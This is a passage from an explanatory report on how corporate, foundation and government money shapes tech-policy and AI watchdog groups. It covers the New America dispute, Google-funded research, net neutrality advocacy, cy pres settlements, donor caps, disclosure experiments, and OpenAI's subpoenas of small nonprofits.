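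Sarah Miller, a member of Lynn's team, told Axios that Schmidt had threatened to withdraw all his funding unless the team left. She was relaying what Slaughter had supposedly told Lynn. Lynn told Axios only that Slaughter had made clear that Google and Schmidt were unhappy and that there were "big problems". Google denied that Schmidt had made any threat and said its funding for 2017 had not changed.

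In a statement published by New America (2017), Slaughter called the idea that Google had lobbied for the expulsion "absolutely false". She said that Open Markets had worked at New America for more than ten years, and blamed Lynn's refusal to meet New America's standards of "openness and institutional collegiality". In a later essay, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, she explained that grants pay New America's researchers and that she had wanted to review Lynn's statement first so that she could give the funder "a heads up". The economist Brad DeLong, who posted the extracts, didn't understand why New America would send promising young staff away with a boss it considered dishonest.

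The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Slaughter says Lynn had to leave because he gave too little notice of his work, but notice mattered largely because that work could cost other programmes money. Even if Schmidt never threatened anyone, New America's wish to keep a donor affected how it treated the donor's critic. The money therefore influenced the think tank, although nobody appears to have changed Lynn's views or the text of his statement.

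Some evidence favours Slaughter. New America's board hired a consultant, who interviewed nearly 40 people connected with the organisation. Most of the employees he spoke to trusted its independence and didn't think pressure from a funder had caused Lynn's departure. New America had also funded the writing of Franklin Foer's book attacking big tech companies. Foer says its chief fundraiser later tried to distance New America from the book, but he heard this second-hand and New America disputes it.

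An earlier episode is harder to blame on Lynn's manner. The head of Sakti3, a battery company, called Slaughter to discuss funding New America and complained about a fellow's reporting on the company. Although the company had only raised the possibility of a gift, Slaughter passed the complaints to the fellow's editor, and later apologised to him for interfering.

Open Markets survived as an independent organization, the Open Markets Institute, and kept its views. It recently applauded an EU decision forcing Google to open its Android phone software to rival AI services.

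### The count of Google-funded papers

In July 2017 a campaign called the Google Transparency Project published *Google Academics Inc*, a list of 329 academic papers from 2005 to 2017 that were connected with Google's money and covered policy questions important to the company. The current version, published under the campaign's later name, the Tech Transparency Project, lists 330. Of these papers, 54% had authors whom Google had funded directly, and 65% did not disclose a link to its money. About a third of the papers concerned antitrust, and the number peaked in 2012, while American and European regulators were investigating Google.

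The project searched for policy papers by people who had received Google awards and papers that thanked Google for support. It also counted authors whose employers had received Google's money, and former students whom Google had paid to spend time at a policy group. Some of these links were remote. Barbara van Schewick, a Stanford law professor, stayed on the list because Google had given $2 million to a centre there, although Stanford said none of the centre's resources paid for her work. The project answered that money is "fungible", meaning that a gift to one part of a university frees money for another.

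Some entries were wrong. Within three days, Tech Transparency Project's *Google Academics Inc. Update* admitted that two authors accused of hiding Google's support had disclosed it. The project also removed two papers by an unpaid affiliate of the Stanford centre and one that its author had published before receiving any Google money. The list counted a 2011 paper as Google-funded because of a fellowship that another author received in 2014. Its omissions included a Georgetown privacy centre that Google supported.

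These corrections hardly change the total. A bigger weakness is that the project didn't count similar papers by authors without links to Google, whereas the study of social media research compared papers with and without company ties. Many scholars would have written about antitrust in 2012 whoever paid them, because the investigations were in the news. The project says most of the papers supported Google's positions, but without a comparison it can't show whether Google's money made that more likely.

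Google replied in *Responding to the “Campaign for Accountability” report on academic research* that many academics on the list had criticised it heavily, and pointed out that the Campaign for Accountability, the nonprofit behind the project, refused to name its own corporate funders. Oracle, a software company then in a bitter lawsuit with Google, was already known to be one of them. An Oracle senior vice president had told Roberts (2016), for *Oracle Is Funding a New Anti-Google Group*, that the company was "absolutely a contributor (one of many)". After the list appeared, Oracle told Fortune (2017) that it had "absolutely nothing to do with this report". Both statements could be true if Oracle funded the project without asking for that study.

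Oracle's motives don't make the list wrong, any more than Google's money makes the papers wrong. But the group had kept its own donors secret while demanding that academics disclose every corporate link.

### Civil rights groups and net neutrality

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally, without blocking websites or charging them for faster delivery. The main American dispute was whether the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) should enforce it under Title II of the Communications Act, which covers telephone companies and other common carriers. Comcast, Verizon and AT&T opposed Title II, as did several prominent civil rights groups that received money from them.

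Many of these groups relied on the Minority Media and Telecommunications Council (MMTC) for advice on FCC matters. It received at least $725,000 from opponents of net neutrality rules between 2009 and 2011, according to the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation. In 2011, about $1.7 million of MMTC's $2 million income came from donors and clients with business before the FCC. The National Urban League had executives from Comcast, Verizon and AT&T on its board. Comcast's foundation gave the league and its affiliates almost $2 million in 2012 and 2013, and Verizon's gave nearly $590,000.

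The groups took a more moderate position with regulators than their critics often suggest. In MMTC's *Comments of the National Organizations* (2010), 16 groups supported an open internet but warned that badly written rules could raise broadband prices for minorities, and they wanted supporters of the rules to prove otherwise. They also suggested that the FCC consider covering search engines, which would have brought Google under the rules alongside the telecom companies.

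By 2014 MMTC led a coalition of 45 groups. It wanted a ban on blocking and a presumption against paid fast lanes, with possible exceptions for services such as telemedicine, according to Turner-Lee's *Protecting the Internet and Consumers Through Congressional Action* (2015). It wanted the FCC to use its legal power under Section 706 rather than Title II, because it thought Title II would discourage investment in poor neighbourhoods. The FCC chose Title II in 2015. In MMTC's *Comments of the National Multicultural Organizations* (2017), 14 groups asked Congress to put net neutrality into law. In the meantime, they wanted the FCC to abandon Title II but keep enforceable rules.

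The Intercept's *Civil Rights Groups, Funded by Telecoms, Back Donald Trump's Plan* (2017) therefore oversimplified in its headline, which called it a plan to "kill net neutrality". The legal classification of internet providers still mattered, because a federal court had ruled in 2014 that the FCC couldn't impose strict equal treatment on companies it didn't class as common carriers. In December 2017 the FCC dropped that classification, known as Title II, along with the bans on blocking and slowing traffic. It granted the part of the groups' request that the companies shared and rejected much of the rest. This doesn't show that the groups' comments made a difference, because the Republican majority had its own reasons for the decision.

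The groups denied that donations had affected their positions. Many of their members still lacked broadband, which gave the groups a plausible reason to side with the telecom companies. Andrew Schwartzman, an MMTC board member, thought its director, David Honig, was "misguided rather than improperly influenced" on some telecom issues.

MMTC's change of position on media ownership is more suspicious. In the 1990s Honig fought News Corp over a rule that stopped one company from owning both a newspaper and a broadcaster in the same city. He later argued for relaxing the rule, after MMTC received more than $440,000 in lunch sponsorships from broadcasting interests that wanted the change. Honig cited the decline of newspapers, which was real, and denied that the money influenced him.

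Other groups did not side with their funders. The National Hispanic Media Coalition supported net neutrality in 2009 and lost all its funding from Verizon, its lawyer told the Center for Public Integrity. It kept its position and continued to receive money from Comcast. In 2014 it joined ColorOfChange and others in asking the FCC to use Title II, as described in Free Press' *New Generation of Civil Rights Leaders Call on FCC* (2014). Supporters of net neutrality also had a rich corporate ally in Google, which had long backed the policy.

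### Settlements with the companies they watch

Privacy groups can also receive money when users sue a tech company. If a settlement would give each user only a few cents, a court may let the money go to nonprofits whose work should benefit the users. Lawyers call this a *cy pres* award. The company often helps choose the recipients.

EFF received $1 million in 2011 from the settlement of a case about Google Buzz, a social network that had exposed users' email contacts. *Google and Facebook's new tactic in the tech wars* (Parloff, 2012) reports that this was about 17% of EFF's revenue that year, but that EFF didn't have to report it as a donation. CDT and a Stanford internet centre each received $500,000. Google had voluntarily given CDT $340,000 the year before, and had given the Stanford centre $400,000, more than half of the centre's revenue.

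The original list left out the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), whose complaint about Buzz had led the Federal Trade Commission to act against Google. EPIC and seven other groups objected that most of the money would go to organisations Google already paid. The judge then gave EPIC $500,000. EPIC was also missing from the proposed list in a similar case against Facebook, although it had complained to the commission about Facebook too. The settlement talks were confidential, so outsiders couldn't tell whether either company had excluded EPIC as punishment.

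EFF, CDT and the Stanford centre all agreed with Google on copyright. Like Google, they opposed a bill against online piracy, and EFF and CDT filed court briefs supporting Google in two important cases. EFF, at least, did not get this position from Google. In 2000, when Google was a small start-up, EFF was already defending a magazine that film studios had sued over software for unlocking DVDs. EFF has also criticised Google and Facebook over privacy. The awards went to groups that were useful allies on one subject and critics on another, which is how a selection effect might work.

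A settlement also gives a company less control than a yearly grant. A judge must approve the settlement, and the company can't take the money back if a recipient later criticises it. EPIC has accepted settlement money and still opposed several settlements, as it explains in its *Amicus Briefs*.

The sums have grown. In August 2026, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld a $62 million settlement over Google's storage of users' locations (*Patacsil v. Google LLC*, 2026). Split among about 247.7 million people, the settlement would have paid each no more than 25 cents. Instead, $42.64 million went to 21 nonprofits that the two sides proposed, an average of about $2 million each. Objectors wanted the money to go to users who filed claims. One judge dissented because the parties had not shown that paying those users was impossible.

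### Free Basics in India

Facebook's Free Basics gave people in poorer countries free mobile access to a limited set of websites, including Facebook. It reached India in 2015 under an earlier name. Supporters said some access was better than none. Opponents said that Facebook would become the gatekeeper for millions of new users and that start-ups outside the free package would struggle to compete.

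In India, programmers, lawyers and journalists, many of them volunteers, ran a campaign called Save the Internet. Facebook responded with newspaper advertisements, billboards and prompts asking its users to write to the telecom regulator. More than a million users did, but the regulator complained that their template messages didn't answer the questions it had asked. In February 2016 the regulator banned operators from charging different prices for data according to content, and Facebook withdrew Free Basics from the country.

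Facebook had far more money than the volunteers and still lost. Its spending may have hurt its case by making a public consultation look like an advertising campaign. But founders of Indian start-ups also spoke out against Free Basics, because they didn't want a foreign company to decide which services people could use for free. The result therefore doesn't show that the volunteers would have won without support from other businesses.

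### Who can afford to attend

Money also affects internet policy by limiting who can take part. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates domain names, holds three public meetings a year in different parts of the world. Anyone may attend, but visitors must normally pay for their flights and hotels. Nonprofits can also attend the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN conference that makes no binding decisions.

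Staff time can cost more than travel. Suppose three ICANN trips cost a small group $3,500 each, and one employee earning $80,000 a year spends a quarter of their time on meetings, calls and documents. The total is $30,500, about two-thirds of it for staff time. A domain name company can treat this as an ordinary business cost because ICANN's rules affect its income. A nonprofit has to find a donor who cares about domain names or rely on someone willing to do the work unpaid.

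ICANN pays for some newcomers and community leaders to travel, and both bodies allow people to take part online. ICANN also gives noncommercial groups six seats on the council that manages its policies on general domain names, as many as it gives commercial users. These measures help, but a reserved seat is less useful if its holder doesn't have time to read the documents. Travel grants also give the funder some say in who attends, and the people ICANN funds are supposed to scrutinise it.

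Poorly funded advocates can still get what they want when businesses come to need it too. For years, privacy advocates objected to ICANN's rule that anyone could look up a domain owner's name and address. Then the EU's new privacy law exposed companies that sell domain names to large fines, which gave them an urgent reason to agree. In May 2018, ICANN let them hide most of this information.

### What "internet freedom" grants left out

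From about 2010, the US government made "internet freedom" part of its foreign policy and paid for tools that helped people abroad avoid censorship and surveillance. New America won State Department and foreign aid contracts worth millions of dollars, partly to develop covert wireless networks for dissidents in Iran, Syria, Libya and Cuba. Steve Clemons, one of its first employees, told Washingtonian that government money "dumbs down institutions".

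The writer Yasha Levine and other critics argued that this funding directed attention to foreign governments and away from surveillance by the US government and American companies. The grants did have that emphasis. Activists could get American money much more easily for helping Iranians avoid censorship than for studying how Google tracked Americans. Google also stood to gain if more countries opened their networks to American services.

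Recipients sometimes criticised the US government anyway. The New America programme that developed the wireless networks published a critical report on the National Security Agency's (NSA) surveillance in 2014. The Tor Project, which makes software for browsing anonymously, long got most of its income from the US government, yet leaked documents showed that the NSA had tried to break Tor's protections. The funding seems to have had more effect on which projects could grow than on what recipients would say. It also made them vulnerable to a change of government, as the 2025 cuts showed.

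### When companies and advocates agree

Companies most readily funded groups that already had some reason to agree with them. Civil rights groups wanted more broadband in poor neighbourhoods, and digital rights groups wanted looser copyright rules. In such cases, influence is hard to tell from sincere agreement. The clearest sign that money changed behaviour comes from New America, where a donor and a critic wanted opposite things. Company money can therefore matter even when interests conflict.

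AI companies and digital rights groups already agree on some questions. EFF, for example, has argued that training AI on copyrighted works is often legal. That position fits its older views on copyright and could save developers billions of dollars. A company could fund that work without changing it. A better test of EFF's independence would be whether it still criticized the company's privacy practices.

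New America's experience is most relevant to large think tanks, where a team that criticises an AI company may share a budget with teams that the company funds. Even if the critics take none of the company's money, colleagues who do may put pressure on them. Settlements could create a less obvious conflict. Privacy lawsuits against chatbot companies could involve hundreds of millions of users owed a few cents each, and the companies might then help choose which watchdogs receive the money instead. A watchdog that refuses donations from AI companies would have to decide whether to refuse that money too.

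## Rules meant to keep funders at a distance, and whether they work

AI watchdogs and their funders have tried several kinds of rules to limit donors' influence. Most of these rules make it harder for a donor to pressure a group it already funds, but few affect which groups donors choose to fund.

### Refusing some donors

The AI Now Institute has refused all corporate donors since it became independent in mid-2022. As a result, no company can threaten to withdraw a grant, and none can help the institute grow because its views suit the company.

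AI Now's ban on company money does not address how foundations choose which groups to fund. Luminate's *The AI Now Institute* records a 2017 commitment of $1.5 million over 44 months, made when the institute still took company money. Ford, MacArthur and Humanity AI have supported AI Now since then. Each of these funders chose it over other groups, and the ban may make their choices matter more because the institute has fewer other sources of money. The ban also leaves some indirect links to the industry, since Ford owns shares in Anthropic. METR has a stricter ban but still depends on the companies for access to their models.

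Data & Society has screened its donors under a written policy since January 2020. It won't take gifts from donors whose identity it doesn't know, though it respects donors' wishes to stay anonymous to the public. It also considers what conditions a donor wants and which other groups the donor supports. These checks can stop a donor from imposing conditions on a gift. But the policy also requires donors to share the institute's values, which makes the institute more likely to be funded by people who already agree with it.

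Some groups promise that donors will have no say over their work. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Our Contributions Policy* (2020) rules out any funder control over what the institute publishes. Staff can cite such a policy when a donor asks for changes. It would have helped less at New America, where the pressure on Barry Lynn came from his own chief executive, who was worried about Google's money.

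### Capping one donor's share

A cap limits how much of a group's income can come from one donor. The president of the Foundation for American Innovation says no funder supplies more than 10% of its revenue, although this may not be a formal rule.

Suppose a watchdog has a budget of $2 million, with $1.2 million from one foundation and $100,000 from each of eight other donors. It then caps each donor's share of its budget at 20%. Without new donors, it can accept only $200,000 from the foundation, because its total budget would fall to $1 million. If the foundation gave $400,000, which is 20% of the old budget, it would be providing a third of the new budget of $1.2 million.

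| | Before the cap | Cap, no new donors | Cap, new donors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest donor | $1.2 million | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| All other donors | $800,000 | $800,000 | $1.6 million |
| Total budget | $2 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| Share lost if the largest donor leaves | 60% | 20% | 20% |

The cap makes a threat from the foundation much less serious, but the watchdog must either halve its budget or double what it raises elsewhere. A real group could face a far larger gap. To keep its $22.7 million a year from Coefficient Giving under a 20% cap, Epoch AI would need about $91 million a year from other sources.

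A cap also achieves little if the donors all think alike. Suppose the watchdog fills its $800,000 gap with four donors who give $200,000 each because the foundation recommended it. No donor supplies more than a fifth of the budget, but $1.2 million still depends on the foundation's approval, as it did before. This could easily happen in AI safety, where Coefficient advises other donors as well as Good Ventures. A stricter cap could count donors who follow the same adviser as one, but even that wouldn't help a group whose views appeal to none of the available donors.

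### Longer grants, endowments and pooled funds

An unrestricted grant lasting several years, such as the Packard Foundation's to the Center for Democracy and Technology, stops the donor from choosing each project and delays the pressure on the recipient to win a renewal.

An endowment goes further, because the group can pay its expenses from the investment returns. Vitalik Buterin's gift gave the Future of Life Institute similar freedom, but few groups will ever get one like it. A watchdog that spends $5 million a year and draws 4% from its endowment would need $125 million. Collins and colleagues write that the vast majority of nonprofits have only enough savings to cover a few months of expenses. An endowed group would also need to sell any shares in AI companies, or its budget would depend on the firms it watches.

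A pooled fund with an independent board makes it harder for one donor to punish a group for one report. But that independence may not last. The AI companies' own industry body now runs the AI Safety Fund, for example. Even an unbiased board can reinforce earlier donors' choices if it rewards groups for past output, as in Holman and Bruner's model.

### Shareholdings, public money and levies

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 made it easy for a watchdog's staff to buy shares in a company they assess. A rule against owning such shares would stop them from profiting from a mild report. US law similarly bars federal officials, in general, from working on matters that would affect a company in which they own more than a small holding. A rule for staff would not cover shares owned by the watchdog's donors.

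Public money frees a group from private donors but makes it depend on a government whose use of AI it may also be watching. An industry levy is a variation in which the law makes companies pay and a public body distributes the money. Britain introduced one for gambling in April 2025, after years of relying on voluntary donations from betting companies to pay for research and treatment. Under a levy, a company can't choose a favourite group or stop paying a critic. But somebody still has to choose the recipients, and a government that dislikes strict rules could appoint people who prefer less critical groups.

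### The tobacco treaty's rule for officials

Other rules apply to the people companies lobby. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty took effect in 2005, and Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. Guidelines that the treaty's members adopted in 2008 advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when necessary to regulate them, and to do so openly. Under the guidelines, governments should also reject partnerships and voluntary codes with the industry, and refuse its contributions unless the law requires them, as with a levy.

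The article limits companies' ability to buy access or goodwill, directly or through a separate organisation. In 2017 Philip Morris International promised about $80 million a year to a new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, and the World Health Organization advised governments not to work with the foundation.

A similar rule for AI would have stopped the British government from accepting OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project. But it would be harder to justify than the tobacco rule. The tobacco guidelines assume that the industry's interests and public health can never be reconciled, which few people would say of AI. Officials also need AI companies' cooperation to test unreleased models. And if the rule covered nonprofits that companies fund, officials would have to know who funds each nonprofit.

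### Whether disclosure helps

Disclosure takes little effort and doesn't restrict who can give. But it can make advice worse, as Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) showed in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, even though readers who know about a conflict of interest can in theory discount the advice.

In the main experiment, which Cain describes in his dissertation, some of the 147 students acted as advisers and examined jars of coins closely. Others saw each jar for about ten seconds and had to estimate its value with an adviser's help. The estimators always earned more for accuracy, as did some advisers, but other advisers earned more when the estimate was too high.

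The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested $16.48. Those with a conflict suggested $20.16 when it was secret and $24.16 when the estimator knew about it. Estimators who knew seemed to discount the advice by about $2.50 more, which wasn't enough to cancel the extra $4 of exaggeration. Their average error was $6.69, compared with $5.14 when the conflict was secret. Advisers may have felt that misleading someone was fairer after a warning, or may have exaggerated more to make up for the discount they expected.

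The students tended to underestimate the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. But *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports similar results from a second experiment, on house prices. Sah later repeated that experiment and again found that disclosure made the advice more biased. Her replication alone gave little or no evidence that disclosure affected the people receiving the advice, but when she combined its results with those of the original, they were financially worse off with disclosure.

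Advisers in these experiments couldn't avoid the conflict of interest, but those in *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) could refuse it. Each adviser knew how many dots in a large grid were filled in and advised someone who could see only a small part of it. Advisers could choose to earn money for an accurate estimate or more for one that was far too high. When their choice would stay secret, 63% took the conflicted deal, compared with 33% when they had to disclose it. Disclosure reduced the average exaggeration from 62 dots to 8.

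That result may be the most relevant to watchdogs, because they can turn down grants. A group that would be embarrassed to list a donor may refuse the money, even if no reader looks at the list. A group with only one possible funder has less choice, so it is more like the advisers in the coin experiment.

Professional standards may matter too. Sah found that disclosure typically made professional doctors and financial advisers less biased, perhaps because it reminded them to put clients first. Watchdog staff may react similarly if they see themselves as serving the public. But Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that the experiments with favourable results often made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. Bias is often unintentional, and a watchdog can easily make honest errors when judging whether an AI model is safe.

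The effect of a disclosure also depends on who makes it. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah 2023) describes an experiment in which 84% of people followed an adviser's recommendation when the adviser told them about a conflict of interest, but only 52% did when a third party told them. Rejecting the advice after the adviser has admitted a conflict can feel like accusing the adviser of dishonesty. A congressional aide might therefore find it easier to resist a lobbyist after learning of the conflict from a public register than after hearing it from the lobbyist. Someone reading a report alone would feel less of this pressure.

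### The case against forced disclosure

Forcing groups to name their supporters can expose those people to retaliation. In 1956 Alabama tried to stop the NAACP from operating in the state and demanded its membership lists. The NAACP refused, and a state court fined it $100,000. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the NAACP, which had shown that members had lost jobs and faced threats when their names became known. The case concerned ordinary members rather than rich donors, but a general right to secrecy would also protect a tobacco company that gives to a civil rights group.

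In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down a California requirement that charities give the state attorney general the same list of major donors they gave the IRS. California had promised to keep the lists confidential but accidentally put nearly 2,000 of them online, and it rarely used them to start investigations. The foundation that sued is part of the Koch political network, but groups with very different politics, including the ACLU, supported it. The IRS can still collect the lists. A law that made every AI watchdog publish its donors would probably face a challenge under this ruling, although a narrower law might survive.

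### OpenAI's subpoenas

A company can also use a lawsuit to demand a critic's records. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit with three full-time employees. Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* that OpenAI also asked for Calvin's private communications about SB 53, a California AI transparency bill that Encode supported. OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project, a small watchdog, and its founder, Tyler Johnston, as well.

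OpenAI was then fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk over its nonprofit mission, and Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that the brief and Encode's funding, which he said was not "fully disclosed", raised legitimate questions about whether Encode was working with OpenAI's competitors. He also said that using a sheriff's deputy to deliver subpoenas was standard and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI lawyer, said the company wanted to know whether the groups' backers owned stakes in its competitors.

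Encode replied that Musk didn't fund it, and it refused to hand over any documents. Calvin said in October that OpenAI had not responded. Calvin accepted, in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, that a subpoena asking only about Encode's funders and contact with Musk might have been in good faith, but he objected that OpenAI had gone much further. Johnston said he would happily have told OpenAI that Musk didn't fund him. He said the company had instead asked, in effect, for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the Midas Project had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring.

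O'Leary's question was reasonable, since several large donors to safety groups have owned shares in Anthropic. But OpenAI could have answered it with a list of major donors, without reading Calvin's messages about a bill. OpenAI also had weak grounds for some of its suspicions. It suspected that another group, CANI, had links to Musk partly because the group's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The couple who owned the house said they had named the company after the street. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised his employer, writing that "this doesn't seem great".

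That August, a federal magistrate judge limited OpenAI's demands for evidence even in its dispute with Musk, blocking further requests about his $97.4 billion offer to buy the company, at least for the time being (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). But a group with three employees can lose weeks of work fighting a subpoena, even if it wins. Sources may also stop talking to a watchdog if they think a company could obtain their messages.

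### Government pressure on donors

Governments have more power than companies to punish donors. In September 2025, a senior Justice Department official told federal prosecutors to prepare investigations of George Soros's Open Society Foundations (Faulders, Mallin and Thomas, 2025, *DOJ official directs prosecutors to prepare probes of George Soros' foundation*). Officials also discussed racketeering charges (Mersie, 2025, *Trump’s scrutiny of nonprofits escalates, with Soros’ OSF at the center*). More than 100 foundations and nonprofits, including Ford and MacArthur, signed a protest letter (The Social Change Nest, *Open Society Foundations Investigation*). Open Society is a major supporter of Access Now, so the threat could affect AI watchdogs even if prosecutors never name one.

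Pressure on nonprofits continued in 2026. In June, federal agents searched the offices of the Ohio Organizing Collaborative, which registers voters, and contacted its employees at home, according to Arnold & Porter's *What to Do if the Government Comes Knocking* (2026). ICNL (2025), updated in October 2026, counted at least 85 congressional investigations of nonprofits since the start of 2025, compared with at least 43 in the previous two years. Some of these investigations may have been justified, but a hostile official can use a public list of donors to decide whom to pressure, and a donor who expects an investigation may give to safer causes.

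Courts have sometimes exempted groups at particular risk from disclosure laws. In 1982 the Supreme Court exempted the Socialist Workers Party from an Ohio law that required campaigns to name their donors, because the party had evidence that its supporters faced harassment. A disclosure law for AI watchdogs could cover only the largest donors and allow similar exemptions. But a government agency might decide who qualified, and the donors most in need of an exemption might be those the government wanted to punish.
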